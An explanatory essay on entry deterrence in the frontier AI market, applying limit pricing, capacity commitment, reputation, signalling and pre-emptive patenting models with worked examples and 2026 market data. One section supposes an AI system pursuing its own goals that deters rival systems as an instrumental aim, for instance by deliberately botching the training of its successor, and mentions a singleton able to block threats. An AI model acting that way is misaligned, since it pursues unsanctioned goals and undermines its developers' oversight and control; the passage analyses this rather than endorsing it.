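# When a leading AI developer or AI system would act to keep rivals from emerging

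## What does it mean to deter a rival, and who could do so in AI?

Entry deterrence is action that an established firm profits from because it keeps a newcomer out of a market or keeps the newcomer weak. Economists call the established firm the incumbent and the newcomer the entrant, meaning a firm that is not yet a serious rival but could become one. They have studied how the two interact since at least the 1950s, and the same questions now arise about the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. In a less familiar version of the problem, the incumbent is an AI system with its own goals and the entrant is another AI system that could displace it.

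Structural barriers, rather than deterrence, account for much of what keeps entrants out. These are costs or scarcities that keep firms out whatever the incumbent does, such as the price of a factory or a shortage of engineers. Economists disagree about how broadly to define them. Joe Bain, in 1956, counted any advantage that lets established sellers hold prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. George Stigler, in 1968, counted only costs that an entrant must bear and that firms already in the industry do not. The difference matters for AI because the largest cost of entry is training a model, and the incumbents had to pay it too. That cost is therefore not a barrier under Stigler's definition, though it may be a very high one under Bain's. Bain's definition fits the present question better because a firm that cannot raise the money stays out even if its rivals once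 had to raise the same sum.

Deterrence also differs from winning with a better product. A firm that builds a better model may ruin its competitors, but it would have wanted the better model anyway. An act counts as deterrence if it is worth doing only because it discourages others from entering.

The same price cut can be entry deterrence or an ordinary way to raise profit, depending on how much sales rise. Suppose a developer sells 100 units of model use a month at $10 each, and each unit costs $4 to supply, for a profit of $600. It then cuts the price to $7. If sales rise to 250 units, profit rises to $750, and the cut makes sense whether or not an entrant is waiting. If sales rise only to 150 units, profit falls to $450, and the developer gives up $150 a month. It might still make the cut, as entry deterrence, if the low price would keep out an entrant that would otherwise push profit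 down to, say, $300.

Actual price cuts are harder to classify as deterrence or ordinary competition. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, told investors that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, read the figure as a hint of pressure from competitors who were cutting their own prices. Newer models may also have been cheaper to run. Lower prices make the market less inviting to newcomers, whatever the motive. Telling these explanations apart would require not just the revenue figure but also the company's costs and some evidence of what its managers expected entrants to do.

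### The supply chain and its costs

An AI product reaches users through a chain of businesses. The chain starts with chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), for which Nvidia is the dominant supplier. Data-centre operators buy the chips, house and power them, and rent out the computing capacity. The largest operators are the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and smaller ones include CoreWeave. Model developers use that capacity for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, on large amounts of data until the model performs well. A company that trains models at or near the highest current capability is a frontier developer. It sells use of its models through an API, an interface that lets other firms' software send requests and receive answers for a fee. Applications, such as coding assistants and customer-service chatbots, are the last link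 in the chain. Other firms build many of these, and frontier developers build some themselves.

Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, identifies four points along this chain where an incumbent could put other companies at a disadvantage: computing resources, data, access to models, and product distribution. Several companies are incumbents at more than one of these points. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that a firm that already owns a global cloud platform can reserve scarce processors for its own use and build its model into software that people already have. The companies also have ties to one another. Shishene Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships, notes that Nvidia sells chips to AI developers while owning stakes in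 some of them, and that SpaceX supplies computing capacity to Anthropic while its own AI business competes directly with Anthropic. Because a company can dominate one stage of the chain and be a newcomer at the next, "incumbent" only has a clear meaning for a given stage.

The cost structure of training favours a market with few firms. A developer pays for training before it knows what the model will be worth, and serving each additional user then costs comparatively little. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $20 a year to serve to each customer. The average cost per customer in the first year is $120 with 10 million customers and $30 with 100 million. The larger developer can charge $50 and make a profit, while the smaller one, with identical technology, would lose $70 per customer at that price. The larger developer has this advantage because of its scale, even if it has done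 nothing to deter the smaller one.

Two things weaken the effect in practice. First, serving customers costs money, because every answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity, whereas copying ordinary software costs almost nothing. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), Anthropic spent $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026 against revenue of $33.2 billion, and more than half of the spending went on computing and infrastructure, a cost that rises with both training and customer use. Second, models age within months, so developers must keep paying to train new ones. An incumbent that stops will soon have an outdated product, and an entrant with enough money can join at the next generation without having paid for the earlier ones.

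The difficulty is having enough money. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $447.5 billion of it due before the end of 2030. Across the industry, Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates that businesses spent $1.70 on using AI for every dollar that went into developing models that year, so development costs equal nearly 60% of what business customers spend.

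### Two cheap routes of entry

An entrant can avoid most of the cost of training by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes these from fully open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code. The weights are usually enough for a business that wants to offer an AI product, since it can rent GPUs, run the model, adjust it with a modest amount of further training, and sell the result. Marciniak lists open weights, smaller models and rented cloud capacity among the developments that lower entry barriers, but adds that they leave entrants dependent on advanced chips and the large clouds.

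Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The entrant sends the stronger model many questions or tasks, usually through its API, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch because the stronger model supplies worked examples that would otherwise require human experts or long trial and error. An entrant can combine the two routes by downloading an open-weight model and distilling a better one into it. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, which gives that model's developer a reason to restrict who may buy access.

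Both routes are better suited to catching up than to overtaking. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. An incumbent's earnings then depend heavily on the length of the lag, during which it has a new capability to itself.

### The market in late 2026

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available models with a score of 368 on the Progress Index, a scale that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the index to measure an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a closed model first reached the same score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached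 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The lag at release has not followed a steady trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Other measures give longer lags:

- The research group Epoch AI found an average of four months between January and May 2026 on its own capability index. The gap in points was about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
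- For cybersecurity skills alone, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found the lag that the title gives.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, arrived at 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are private.

The last comparison suggests that the shorter estimates somewhat understate how far open models lag. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or by accident, to test questions they have seen, and open-weight developers may do this more. Raschka also points out that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. So three months is probably near the low end of the range, and most of a year is possible for some abilities. How much the lag matters depends on the work. Mozilla campaigns for openness, and its *The State of Open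 Source AI* (2026) argues that either kind of model will do for tasks shorter than about eight hours.

Sales are much more lopsided than capability. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic took 55% of what businesses spent on model APIs in 2026, up from 40% a year earlier. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its estimate deserves some caution. In the same data, open models made up 19% of usage but only 4% of spending. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, reports average prices of $0.13 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers bill) for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. That difference is enough to account for the gap between open models' shares of usage and spending. Chinese models took 89% of spending on open models.

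The race is closer when measured by customers. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that 44.8% of businesses using Ramp, an expense-management company, paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Many presumably paid both. SpaceXAI, the AI business within SpaceX, was at 6.3%, up from 4.1% a month before. Anthropic reported $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in the newsletter *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, put OpenAI's at $10 billion, more than half of it from businesses. Positions can also shift quickly on a single channel. On November 30, Google's models drew more spending than Anthropic's on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). None of these figures covers the consumers who use free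 chatbots.

AI has several leaders, and they compete hard. Kharazian found that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in one month, and Jing cites the economist Jason Furman's description of the market as "fiercely competitive". Each leader has less reason than a monopolist to sacrifice profit to keep an entrant out, because the other leaders would share the benefit without paying for it. Competition among leaders also makes their motives harder to infer, because a price cut that one leader aims at another will also hurt entrants.

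### A company or an AI system as the deterrer

A company that deters entry usually does so for profit, but it can have other aims too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. Such a company could restrict a rival because it believes the rival is dangerous, because the restriction is profitable, or both. It could use commercial means, such as prices, contracts and acquisitions, or political ones, such as lobbying. Competition law applies to all of its commercial conduct, and courts can fine the company, demand its internal documents and question its executives.

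An AI system would differ on each of these points. Its goals would come from its training and might not be the ones its developers intended. Even if it didn't care about profit, or about dominance for its own sake, another capable system might get in the way of its goals. Preventing that could be an instrumental goal, meaning something an agent seeks because it helps with many different final goals. Some writers extend this reasoning to a singleton, a single decision-maker able to prevent any threat to its position. The system's means would depend on what people had let it do. One that helps to train its own successor could deliberately do it badly, and one with broad access to computer networks would have more options. Competition law can do little to such a system directly, since a court cannot fine a model or put it under oath. Liability would fall on the company that runs it, which might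 not know what the system was doing. The restraints on the system itself are technical, such as limits on its permissions, monitoring, and the ability to shut it down.

From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a company or its AI system is deterring a rival. Suppose a company's AI agent sets prices low enough to drive off a new competitor. If the agent does this because the company wants the competitor gone, the company is deterring the competitor and the agent is its tool. The agent itself is deterring the competitor only if it acts on a goal that the company did not give it.

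## When does keeping a rival out pay?

Keeping a rival out pays only if it costs the incumbent less than letting the rival in. Joe Bain distinguished three outcomes in 1956, and *Strategic Investment*, Ellison's MIT lecture slides, still starts from them. Entry is blockaded if the rival would stay out even if the incumbent ignored it. It is deterred if the rival would otherwise come in and the incumbent acts to prevent that. It is accommodated if prevention is impossible or too expensive, so the incumbent prepares to share the market. One market can pass through all three as the cost of entry changes.

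### Limit pricing and a worked example

Bain thought incumbents deterred entry mainly through limit pricing, which means charging less than the monopoly price so that entry looks unprofitable. In Franco Modigliani's more precise 1958 version, the entrant expects the incumbent to keep producing the same quantity after entry. The entrant's output would then add to the total and push the price down, and the entrant stays out if the lower price would not cover its costs.

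In a simple example, the price is 100 minus the total output of all firms, and production costs nothing. The incumbent first commits to an output K. The entrant sees K and decides whether to pay a fixed cost F to enter. If it enters, it chooses its output q.

The entrant decides last, so the analysis starts with its decision. If it enters, the price is 100 − K − q and its revenue is q(100 − K − q). Revenue is highest when q is (100 − K)/2, where the price is also (100 − K)/2 and revenue is (100 − K)²/4. The entrant stays out if this is no more than F, that is, if K is at least 100 − 2√F.

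An incumbent with no potential rival would sell 50 units at a price of 50 and earn 2,500. An entrant facing that output could collect 625. If F is 625 or more, entry is blockaded, and the incumbent can behave like any monopolist.

If F is lower, the incumbent can either deter the entrant or accommodate it. To deter entry, it raises output to 100 − 2√F, which lowers the price to 2√F. To accommodate entry, it chooses the K that earns the most given the entrant's response, which is again 50 with these numbers. The entrant then adds 25 units, the price falls to 25, and the incumbent earns 1,250. Deterrence earns more than 1,250 if F is above about 54.

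| Entry cost F | Output needed to deter | Incumbent's profit if it deters | Profit if it accommodates | Outcome | Price customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90 | 900 | 1,250 | Accommodated | 25 |
| 100 | 80 | 1,600 | 1,250 | Deterred | 20 |
| 225 | 70 | 2,100 | 1,250 | Deterred | 30 |
| 400 | 60 | 2,400 | 1,250 | Deterred | 40 |
| 625 | 50 | 2,500 | – | Blockaded | 50 |

Deterrence can leave customers better or worse off than entry, which would bring the price to 25. When the entry cost F is 100, the incumbent has to hold the price at 20 to keep the entrant out, so customers do better. When F is 400, a price of 40 is enough, and they do worse. Customers pay more under deterrence than under entry once F exceeds about 156. In both examples they pay less than the 50 that a monopolist with no possible rival would charge, so a judgement about harm depends on whether deterrence is compared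 with entry or with that monopoly.

The cost of entry also matters. At F = 225, customers pay 30 instead of 25 without the entrant, but customers and firms together are slightly better off (4,550 compared with 4,462.5) because nobody has spent 225 on entering. Mankiw and Whinston (1986) identified the general reason in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*. Part of an entrant's revenue comes from business taken from incumbents, which benefits the entrant but not society, so markets for identical products tend to attract too many firms. The example leaves out any benefit from variety, so it understates the value to society of an AI model that could do something the existing ones could not.

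### Capacity as a commitment

The example makes the strong assumption that the incumbent keeps its output at K whatever the entrant does. Suppose F = 100, the incumbent is selling 80 units, and the entrant comes in anyway with 10. If the incumbent holds its output at 80, the price falls to 10 and it earns 800. If it cuts back to 45, the price is 45 and it earns 2,025. An entrant that foresees the cut has no reason to be deterred by the 80 units. The incumbent needs a commitment, a step that is costly to reverse and so makes its later response believable.

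Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, proposed productive capacity as that step. Factories are hard to undo, and an incumbent with enough of them could make any newcomer unprofitable. It would not need to run them all before a rival entered. In the example, it might build capacity for 80 units, sell 50 at the monopoly price and hold the remaining capacity in reserve. Customers would then not get the lower limit price, and the spare capacity would be a waste.

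Unused capacity deters entry only if the incumbent would want to use it once the entrant had arrived, a limit associated with *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit 1979; journal version 1980). If the two firms in the example chose their outputs at the same time after entry, each would produce about 33 units and earn about 1,111. More than half of an 80-unit capacity would then sit idle. An entrant with an entry cost of 100 could work this out in advance and would enter.

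Capacity deters entry better when it is expensive and the incumbent has already paid for it. Suppose each unit of capacity costs 40 to build and nothing to run. The incumbent can't recover that 40 by producing less, while the entrant has yet to spend it. After entry, the incumbent would be willing to run up to about 47 units, compared with 20 if both firms still had to buy their capacity. At F = 100, it can deter the entrant by building 40 units, for a profit of 800, compared with 450 if it builds less and lets the entrant in. All 40 units would be in use, so an outsider couldn't detect the deterrence by looking for idle plants.

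Growth in demand complicates this, because the incumbent may use today's idle capacity next year. *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity* (Robles, 2000) extends the Dixit kind of model to two periods to examine that case. The case fits AI, where developers sign for data centres years before they need them. Anthropic's spending commitments are hard to reverse and would make a threat to go on serving customers more believable. But Anthropic could have made the same commitments because it expected demand, without considering entrants.

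The threat is weaker with computing capacity than with a single-purpose factory, because a developer that loses customers can use its chips for training or rent them out, and it may prefer that to flooding the market with cheap answers. Capacity is also scarce, and a developer that already sells everything it can serve cannot threaten to sell more. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models developers that compete on price but face hard limits on their computing for answering requests. In the model, those limits keep prices above cost even when competition is intense.

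An incumbent AI developer can keep a rival out by committing to a low price or by keeping its model closed. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a market in which an incumbent supplies a business that deploys its model, and an entrant may try to win that business in a second period. A published API price, or a licence that fixes the fee for a contract period, makes a low fee credible because the incumbent can't raise it once the entrant has gone. Alternatively, the incumbent can keep its model closed enough that entry would lose money even at the monopoly fee. The incumbent can then charge that fee in full, so a developer that considered only profit would choose secrecy over low prices wherever secrecy was enough to keep the entrant out. Developers also give safety reasons for keeping models closed, and outsiders can't tell from the choice alone which motive was behind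 it.

### The cost of the frontier and cheap imitation

The closest thing to F in AI is what a developer spends on research, failed experiments and the final training run to reach the frontier, before it makes its first sale. If that cost is large enough compared with what a newcomer could earn, entry is blockaded and the leaders don't have to do anything to keep newcomers out.

Distillation and open-weight models reduce F for anyone content to imitate. In the example, once F falls below 625, the incumbent has to cut its price below 50 to keep the entrant out. By the time F reaches 54, the price is down to about 15 and the incumbent's profit has halved. Below 54, deterrence is no longer worth the lost profit, so the incumbent lets the imitator in and the price rises to 25. Customers are therefore best off when F is just above 54.

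The incumbent would much rather raise F than cut its price. With F at 25, it accommodates the rival and earns 1,250. If it could make imitation so hard that F rose to 400, it would earn 2,400, so it would pay up to 1,150 to bring that about. This gives a developer a commercial motive to block distillation, in addition to any concern about copies that lack its safeguards.

Imitators also arrive late, and the longer the delay, the less a leader gains from deterring them. Suppose a generation of models sells for twelve months, the incumbent holds its output steady throughout, and an equally good imitation appears after three months, near the low end of the estimated lags for open-weight models. The imitator collects nine months of revenue instead of twelve, so it is easier to deter. But the incumbent also loses less by accommodating it, since it has the first three months to itself. The range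 of entry costs at which deterrence is the best choice shrinks from 54–625 to about 70–469. With a lag of eight months, it shrinks to about 73–208.

All of this assumes that the entry cost, F, is fixed and that the incumbent knows it. In a research race, the cost of catching up depends partly on how much the leader spends. The incumbent may also not know F, a problem that *Optimal entry deterrence under uncertainty* (Hartl, Kort and Wrzaczek, 2024) builds into its model. If the incumbent in the example thought F was equally likely to be 100 or 400, it could keep the entrant out in either case by producing 80 units, for a profit of 1,600. It would do better on average by producing 60 units. That would earn 2,400 if F is 400 and the entrant stays out, and 1,200 if F is 100 and the entrant comes in, for an average of 1,800. So entry by a low-cost imitator doesn't show that the incumbent made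 no attempt at deterrence, or that the attempt was a mistake.

### Reputation

An incumbent might also fight one entrant at a loss to deter others. For example, a developer that sells to law firms, hospitals and banks could cut its prices for law firms below cost when the first start-up specialising in law appears, hoping that no start-up would then enter medicine.

Fighting one rival to deter others is surprisingly hard to justify if everyone reasons perfectly. The economist Reinhard Selten showed this in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), which imagines a chain store facing a series of possible entrants, one town after another. In the version that later papers used, the store earns more than 1 in a town with no entry, 0 if it gives way to an entrant, and −1 if it fights. The entrant gets 0 for staying out, a gain b of less than 1 if the store gives way, and b − 1, a loss, if the store fights.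 In the last town the store has no later entrants to deter, so it gives way and the entrant comes in. The entrant in the town before knows that fighting cannot change what happens in the last town, so it comes in too. The same reasoning carries back to the first town, so the store never fights. Selten found this so far from plausible behaviour that he looked to limits on human rationality for an explanation.

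Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that even when all players are perfectly rational, an ordinary store has a reason to fight early on if entrants think there is some small chance that it is a "strong" store, one that prefers fighting. Giving way once would prove that the store was ordinary and bring in every later entrant. With n towns left, an entrant stays out if the chance that the store is strong is greater than bⁿ.

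With b at one half and a one-in-ten chance that the store is strong, entrants stay out until only three towns remain. At that point an ordinary store would fight a third of the time. Together with the chance that the store is strong, this makes the risk of a fight 40%, and the entrant enters. If the chance of a strong store is only one in a thousand, entrants still stay out while more than ten towns remain. Entrants can stay out even if they all know that the store is ordinary, provided they are not sure that the other entrants know it.

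The conditions are harder to meet in AI than the tiny probabilities suggest. The incumbent must expect many further challenges and care about them. Kreps and Wilson found that a store that discounts the future steeply gives way at the first entry. If an undisturbed town is worth 2, the store gives way when it values the next encounter at less than a third of the present one. Developers whose models age within months have some reason to discount the future too. Entrants can also have reputations to protect. When neither side is sure how tough the other is, each may keep fighting in the hope that the other will give up first, and the resulting price war costs both of them money. Amazon, which entered the open-weight market with Ergo, could afford a long price war.

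### Price as a signal of low cost

A low price can also discourage entry without any threat, by leading the entrant to expect to do badly. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked this out in 1982. An entrant that is unsure of the incumbent's costs may take a low price as evidence that the incumbent is an efficient competitor. If everyone knows those costs, Ellison explains, today's price has no bearing on what happens after entry.

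This example uses the same demand curve as the earlier one, but over two periods. The incumbent's cost per unit is either 0 or 40, and only the incumbent knows which. The entrant's cost per unit is 40, and it must pay another 100 to enter. If it enters, it learns the incumbent's cost, and both firms choose their outputs simultaneously. Before the entry cost, the entrant would earn 400 against a high-cost incumbent, so it should enter, but only about 44 against a low-cost one, so it should stay out.

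A low-cost monopolist would normally charge 50 and a high-cost one 70. But a high-cost incumbent could also charge 50 to make the entrant think its costs are low. That would cost it 400 in the first period and, if the entrant believed it, gain it 500 in the second. The low-cost incumbent can distinguish itself by charging about 47.6, because matching that price would cost a high-cost firm more than 500. The entrant can then tell which type it faces, so it enters exactly when it would have with full information. Customers get a lower price in the first period without any loss of entry.

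Customers do worse in the long run in the other case, where the entrant starts out more than about 84% sure that the incumbent has low costs. The entrant will then stay out unless it learns something new. Both kinds of incumbent can charge 50, so the entrant learns nothing from the price, and a high-cost incumbent avoids competition it would otherwise have faced.

Outsiders cannot easily see how much a frontier developer spends to answer a request, so they cannot easily tell whether falling API prices reflect real efficiency or a developer selling below cost to look efficient. An entrant can reduce this uncertainty by running an open-weight model of similar ability on rented GPUs and measuring the cost.

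Incumbents may cut prices even when this fools nobody, an effect called signal jamming. In Ellison's example, two firms are equally unsure about demand. One overproduces so that the low market price will make the other pessimistic. The other expects this and corrects for it, so it leaves the market exactly when it would have left anyway. The first firm still cannot stop overproducing, because if it cut back to a normal output, the price would be higher than its rival expected, and the rival would conclude that demand was strong.

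### When to invest heavily and when lightly

Capacity and low prices both make the incumbent a more dangerous competitor, but not every investment does. In 1984, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole sorted investments by their effect on the entrant's profit after entry. An investment makes the incumbent "tough" if it lowers that profit and "soft" if it raises it. Cutting its own costs makes the incumbent tough. Advertising that enlarges the whole market makes it soft, because the entrant shares in the new demand.

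An incumbent that wants to deter entry does more of what makes it tough, and less of what makes it soft, than it would if no entrant existed. If it expects to accommodate the entrant, the right policy also depends on how the firms will compete. When they compete by choosing quantities, being tough helps the incumbent, because the entrant responds to a larger rival by producing less. When they compete on price, being tough hurts the incumbent, because the entrant responds to a low price by lowering its own. The names in the table are Fudenberg and Tirole's.

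| What the incumbent faces | Investment that makes it tough | Investment that makes it soft |
|---|---|---|
| Entry it wants to deter | Invest heavily ("top dog") | Invest lightly ("lean and hungry") |
| Entry it accommodates, with competition in quantities | Invest heavily ("top dog") | Invest lightly ("lean and hungry") |
| Entry it accommodates, with competition in prices | Invest lightly ("puppy dog") | Invest heavily ("fat cat") |

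Learning by doing is a tough investment that resembles what AI developers do. If a firm learns to serve customers more cheaply by serving more of them now, an incumbent that wants to deter rivals will sell more today than would maximise its current profit. Tying is also tough. If a firm sells a product it monopolises only in a package with a second product, it loses a sale of the first whenever it loses a sale of the second, so it competes harder for each customer. Long-term contracts that penalise customers for leaving are tough too.

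Publishing research is a soft investment for a frontier developer, because a paper that explains a better training method raises the profit of anyone who can use it. A leader intent on deterring entry would publish less, but so would one worried about dangerous uses. Under this classification, a leader that wants to deter entry, unlike one worried only about danger, should also hold back soft investments that pose no conceivable danger, such as tools that make it easy for customers to switch suppliers.

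Whether developers compete on quantity or price may depend on the supply of chips. When computing is scarce, each developer's sales depend on the capacity it arranged long before, so competition looks more like a choice of quantities. Price matters more when computing is plentiful, and a leader that has given up on deterrence would then do better to avoid provoking the entrant, for instance by aiming at different customers.

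### Several incumbents

AI has several leading developers, and each might leave the work of keeping new rivals out to the others. *Entry Deterrence, Concentration, and Merger Policy* (Das Varma and De Stefano, 2022) calls this free-riding on a public good.

*Entry Deterrence and the Free Rider Problem* (Gilbert and Vives, 1986) found that this does not happen in a market like the one in the example, and that incumbents may even deter entry when all of them would earn more by allowing it. The output that keeps the entrant out also brings in revenue, so each firm wants to supply more of it.

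The example gives the same result with two incumbents and an entry cost of 36. A single incumbent would accommodate the entrant, since 36 is below the threshold of 54. Two incumbents that both expected entry would produce about 33 units each and earn about 556 each. But either could then raise its output to about 55, keep the entrant out by itself and earn 656. The other would not accept such a small share without getting something in return, and they can settle at 44 units each, which is just enough to deter entry and earns each of them 528. Neither would then want to cut its output, because the entrant would come in and the firm that cut back would earn at most 392. Both incumbents are worse off than if they had let the entrant in, and customers pay 12 instead of about 17.

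Later work found conditions under which incumbents do free-ride. Gilbert and Vives assume that everyone knows exactly how much output will keep the entrant out, so each incumbent knows that its own contribution is decisive. Waldman (1987), in *Noncooperative Entry Deterrence, Uncertainty, and the Free Rider Problem*, dropped that assumption and found that incumbents then do too little to deter entry with some kinds of investment but not others. The first of the *Essays in industrial organization*, from Purdue University, also finds that when products differ, incumbents can end up allowing entry even though deterring it would have made them all better off. AI models differ, and nobody knows exactly what would stop an entrant, so Gilbert and Vives's result probably overstates how willingly AI leaders would share the work of deterring entry.

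Whether keeping a rival out pays depends more on the method than on the number of leaders. Lobbying for a rule that burdens newcomers brings in no revenue of its own. Suppose a campaign costs 100 and reduces the chance of entry by 20 percentage points, and each of two incumbents would lose 300 if the entrant came in. The campaign is worth only 60 to each firm, so neither would pay for it alone, even though it is worth 120 to the two together. Price cuts and extra capacity also bring in customers, so a leader might undertake them alone.

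Firms that merge no longer free-ride on each other's efforts to keep rivals out. Das Varma and De Stefano illustrate this with Comcast's proposed purchase of Time Warner Cable in 2014. The two cable companies served different areas and hardly competed, but both stood to lose customers to streaming services such as Netflix, and both would have gained from defeating rules that stopped them from slowing their rivals' video. A combined company would have had more reason to fight those rules than either had alone. A merger between direct competitors also raises the profits they could lose to an entrant, which gives them more reason to keep entrants out, although higher profits also attract entrants. The frontier developers have not merged, but any tie that gives one leader a share of another's profits would weaken the incentive to free-ride in the same way.

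Having several incumbents can also help an entrant. *Entry Deterrence in a Duopoly Market* (Dana and Spier, 2007) considers a newcomer with no cost advantage and no way of reaching customers, which produces first and then offers its output to two incumbents. Each incumbent will pay for the extra profit and to keep the goods from its competitor. Their bidding can make entry worthwhile, whereas a single incumbent would have nobody to bid against. An AI start-up with a good model and no customers is in a similar position if two leading developers want its technology.

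### The contestable-markets objection

In 1982 William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed a theory that makes much of the concern about deterrence look misplaced. They called a market contestable if firms can enter and leave freely, newcomers have the same technology as incumbents, and no firm has to spend money it can't recover when it leaves. If an incumbent in such a market charged too much, an entrant could undercut it, collect the profit and leave before the incumbent could respond. Fear of this "hit and run" entry would keep prices down even with a single seller. On that view, Anthropic's large share of business spending on model APIs would be little evidence of its power to raise prices.

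Some of this holds in models of AI markets. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes businesses that pay a provider to use its model. If a second provider could enter, the businesses have a better alternative, and the first provider's fees go down. An available open-weight model has a similar effect because it also changes what a business can do without the provider.

The usual reply concerns sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover when it leaves the market. An entrant can resell its chips or stop renting them, but it cannot recover what it spent on a training run, and the resulting model loses value as newer ones appear. The less an entrant stands to lose, the lower the incumbent must hold its price to keep it out. If an entrant in the worked example paid 400 to enter but could get 300 back by selling its equipment, it would risk only 100, and the incumbent would have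 to hold its price at 20 instead of 40.

Hit-and-run entry also depends on speed. A developer can change its API prices in a day, whereas a newcomer needs months to train a frontier model, so the high price that attracted the newcomer may be gone before it has anything to sell. An alternative provider may also be short of computing capacity. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* includes the case where taking on one more client becomes so expensive that the client has to stay with its original supplier.

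Airlines were the favourite example in the theory of contestable markets, since a carrier can lease its aircraft and move them to another route. But the industry became concentrated after the United States deregulated it. Frontier AI development fits the theory less well because its sunk costs are much larger than those of an airline route. Businesses that build applications on other companies' models fit it better, because they pay for the model as they use it and can close down without having paid to train one.

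## Does a leader in AI research outspend its challengers?

An incumbent can also keep rivals out by inventing the next product before they do. Economists disagree about whether a dominant firm has good reason to try. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) traces the dispute to Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow. Schumpeter argued in 1942 that innovation needs the temporary monopolies that pioneers enjoy. Arrow showed in 1962 that a monopolist may invest too little because a successful invention reduces its existing profits.

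### The replacement effect

*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the difference between what it earns if it invests in research and what it earns if it doesn't. A monopolist earns well without inventing anything, so an invention partly replaces profits it already had. Economists call this the replacement effect.

With the earlier demand curve, where the price is 100 minus total output, a monopolist whose technology costs 60 per unit earns 400. A discovery that cut the cost to zero would raise its profit to 2,500, a gain of 2,100. In a competitive industry, the price is already down to 60 and nobody makes a profit, so an inventor would gain the full 2,500. Arrow called such an innovation drastic, because the inventor can charge the monopoly price of 50 without being undercut by firms using the old technology. If the old technology cost only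 40, the inventor would have to keep its price just below that and would earn 2,400. The monopolist would gain 1,600, so it would still have the weaker incentive to innovate.

Arrow's result concerns cheaper ways of making the same product. For new products, *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation* (Moresi and Schwartz, 2023) finds that a monopolist can have the stronger incentive to innovate if the new product is merely different from the old one, but not if it is simply better. Most new AI models are meant to be better than their predecessors, so they are closer to Arrow's case.

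But Arrow also assumed that no rival could make the discovery if the monopolist didn't, which isn't true for frontier developers. If a developer doesn't replace its own model, a competitor will probably do so within months, so the developer has little to gain by waiting.

### Paying to stay alone

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modeled a case in which a rival can also make the discovery. An incumbent and an entrant compete for a patent, and whichever spends more on research gets it. Suppose the patent covers a new way to make a product as good as the incumbent's at the same production cost, which is zero as in the original example. The incumbent earns 2,500 if it remains the only seller, but each firm earns about 1,111 if the entrant gets the patent. The incumbent would therefore pay up to about 1,389 to keep the entrant out, while the entrant would pay at most about 1,111 to get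 in.

The incumbent wins the patent by spending slightly more than 1,111. It can outbid the entrant because two competing firms together earn 278 less than a monopolist. The patent adds nothing to what the incumbent can already produce, and the incumbent may never use it, so this is entry deterrence in the strict sense.

The result is fragile, as the same example shows when one assumption changes at a time.

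| Situation | Most the incumbent would pay | Most the entrant would pay | Who gets the patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One incumbent, one entrant, one patent | 1,389 | 1,111 | Incumbent |
| The winner can sell the patent to the loser | 1,250 | 1,250 | Whoever does research more cheaply |
| Either of two patents would let the entrant in | 1,389 for both | 1,111 for either | Entrant gets one |
| Two incumbents already share the market | 486 each | 625 | Entrant, unless the incumbents pay jointly |
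| The innovation is drastic | 2,500 | 2,500 | A tie |

Salant (1982) objected in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that an entrant that wins the patent can sell it to the incumbent. The two can then share the 278 that competition would have cost them. The table assumes an even split, but the two firms bid the same amount however they divide it. The firm that is better at research then wins, and the incumbent no longer has a special reason to pre-empt.

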